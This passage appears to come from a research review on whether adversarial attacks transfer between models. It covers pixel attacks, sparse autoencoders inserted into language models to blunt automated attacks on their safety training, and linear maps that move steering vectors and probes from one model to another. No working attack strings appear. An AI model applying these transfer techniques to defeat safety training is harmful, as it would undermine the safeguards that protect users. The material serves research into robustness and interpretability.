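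These attacks all use faint pixel noise to alter a whole layer's activations, so none is a feature-level attack in the sense of changing something a person can name. "Shape" and "texture" describe what DINO and MAE tend to represent, but nobody could look at the noise and say which shape or texture it had changed. The results are good evidence that shared features help attacks transfer, but they don't show whether people can describe those features.

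### Putting a sparse autoencoder in the way

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether attacks are less likely to transfer when the activation at one layer of a language model is replaced with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. They did this in six models from three families, without changing the models' weights, and then ran two automated text attacks against the models' safety training.

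The two attacks had median transfer rates of 8.75% and 15.25% between different ordinary models, and 2.65% and 5.35% between different models that both contained an SAE. The 95% confidence intervals for the two kinds of model overlap for the first attack but not for the second.

The evidence on sparsity comes from a different test, which took attacks built against a model and tried them on the same model with an SAE inserted. In Gemma-2-9B, 0.9% of attacks succeeded when the SAE had about 11 active latents and 21.2% when it had about 310, with the rate rising at each step in between. This shows that a sparser SAE is better at disrupting attacks on its own model, which isn't quite the same as reducing transfer between models.

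A sparser SAE also tends to reconstruct the activation less accurately, so the attack might fail just because the SAE has discarded details the attack depends on. Adding random errors of the same size to the activation would show whether the failure depends on the SAE's dictionary or whether any error of that size would cause it.

Saiyed and colleagues also found that attacks made on different models shared many of their most active latents. The average overlap was 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 between attacks and random text. They argue that the attacks transfer because they converge on a common set of features. But automated attacks tend to produce similar-looking gibberish, which could activate the same latents whether or not it affects safety. A better comparison would be gibberish that the same search produced but that failed as an attack.

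### Finding the feature again

Although copying an activation edit usually fails, the proof also indicates how to fix it. In the two-network example, the matrix $M=Q^{-1}$ turns the first network's activations into the second's. If the attacker applies $M$ to the edit before adding it, the change in the second network's output is

$$\tilde w\cdot M\delta=w^{\top}QQ^{-1}\delta=w\cdot\delta$$

This is the full original effect, whatever $Q$ is. For real models, nobody knows $M$ in advance, but researchers can estimate it by running the same texts through both models and fitting a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. *PRISM* (2026) does this between smaller and larger models of the same family, using only harmless inputs to fit the map.

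Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that transferring a direction to another model requires a different rule for detecting a concept than for steering. A steering vector is a change in the activation, so it goes through the forward map from the first model to the second. A detector multiplies an activation by weights, so it goes through the transpose of the reverse map. An SAE latent has one vector of each kind, so transferring it would require both rules, although they give the same result if the map is a rotation.

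Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps on neutral text between versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, then used them to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred detectors kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own detectors. The steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than the detectors did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria they had set beforehand. The tendency makes sense because two models can represent the same information and still use it differently.

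Smaller studies also report partial success. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved steering vectors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, and the effects followed a similar trend in most cases. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took vectors that change the language of a model's answers and moved them from a small Gemma model to a larger one. The moved vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few results in between.

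The clearest results for nameable features come from Murphy and Brostow. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a single rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to map the directions for 300 other words from the first model to the second. They then steered the second model with each mapped direction and compared the effect on about 2,500 other words with the effect of that model's own direction for the same word. A well-mapped "dog" direction, for example, should increase the model's tendency to produce "puppy" more than its tendency to produce "carburetor".

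| Map between models | Correlation, middle layer | Correlation, late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted with the words shuffled | 0 or below | 0 or below |

These are averages over 56 pairs of models from different families. The shuffled rotation fails, and a copied vector should fail in much the same way. The correct rotation does nearly as well as a map that can also stretch and skew the space, so most of what a linear map can fix seems to be differences in orientation.

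A rotated direction from a text model can even work on images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" in a Llama model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to a vision-language model's image activations for a photograph of two dogs. When they did this to one half of the picture, the model usually reported an elephant only in that half. Across all the pairs of objects they tried, this worked 92% of the time, compared with 100% for the vision-language model's own vectors.

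Transfer was much weaker between language models and image classifiers trained without text. Rotated vectors had 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, and about two-thirds of the increase in an image class's score was shared with related classes. A rotated "elephant" vector may therefore raise the scores of large animals in general, with little effect specific to elephants.

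One could also match features through a dictionary shared by two models, in which each latent has a separate direction in each model. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) tests part of this idea by mapping latent values from a smaller model's SAE to the activations of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Steering with the result worked better than steering with a direct map of the smaller model's activations. This is consistent with the latents capturing something the models share, though the SAE may also help by removing noise from the vector before mapping.

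All these methods require access to the inside of both models, which limits their use as attacks. An attacker who can compute activations in the second model could usually find a better steering vector there directly, unless they have labelled examples of the concept in only one model. For diagnosis, a map provides a better test than looking for two latents with the same label, because labels often predict the effects of steering poorly. If a vector causes a fault in one model, and causes the same fault in another after being converted by a map fitted on unrelated text, the models probably share that fault. So far, researchers have mostly tested such maps on ordinary concepts, such as elephants and sentiment.

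### The comparison nobody has made

None of the studies discussed so far tests both an attack chosen through a dictionary and a pixel or token attack of the same budget on a second model. Li's team changed words to switch SAE latents in one language model and ran the altered texts through another, but didn't include an attack aimed at the model's output. Casper's team tested patches made with a generator on a network outside the ensemble used to make them, but didn't include a pixel patch for comparison. The toy networks that shared overlapping features were vulnerable to the same attacks, but these were ordinary gradient attacks that nobody had chosen for their meaning.

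A fairly simple experiment could test whether these attacks transfer. Researchers could take two language models with SAEs, use a map to match their latents, and let each attack change one token. One attack would try to switch off a named latent that the first model needs for the right answer, and another would aim directly at a chosen wrong answer. A random token would be the control. Researchers would then count how often each change produced the same wrong answer in the second model, and check whether the matching latent switched off there too.

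Gupta and colleagues' proof gives no reason to expect one attack to transfer better than the other, since both change the input. The dictionary would help only if it led the search towards features that both models use in the same way. The results for slightly robust networks make this plausible, but an SAE trained on one model could just as easily lead the search towards features peculiar to that model.
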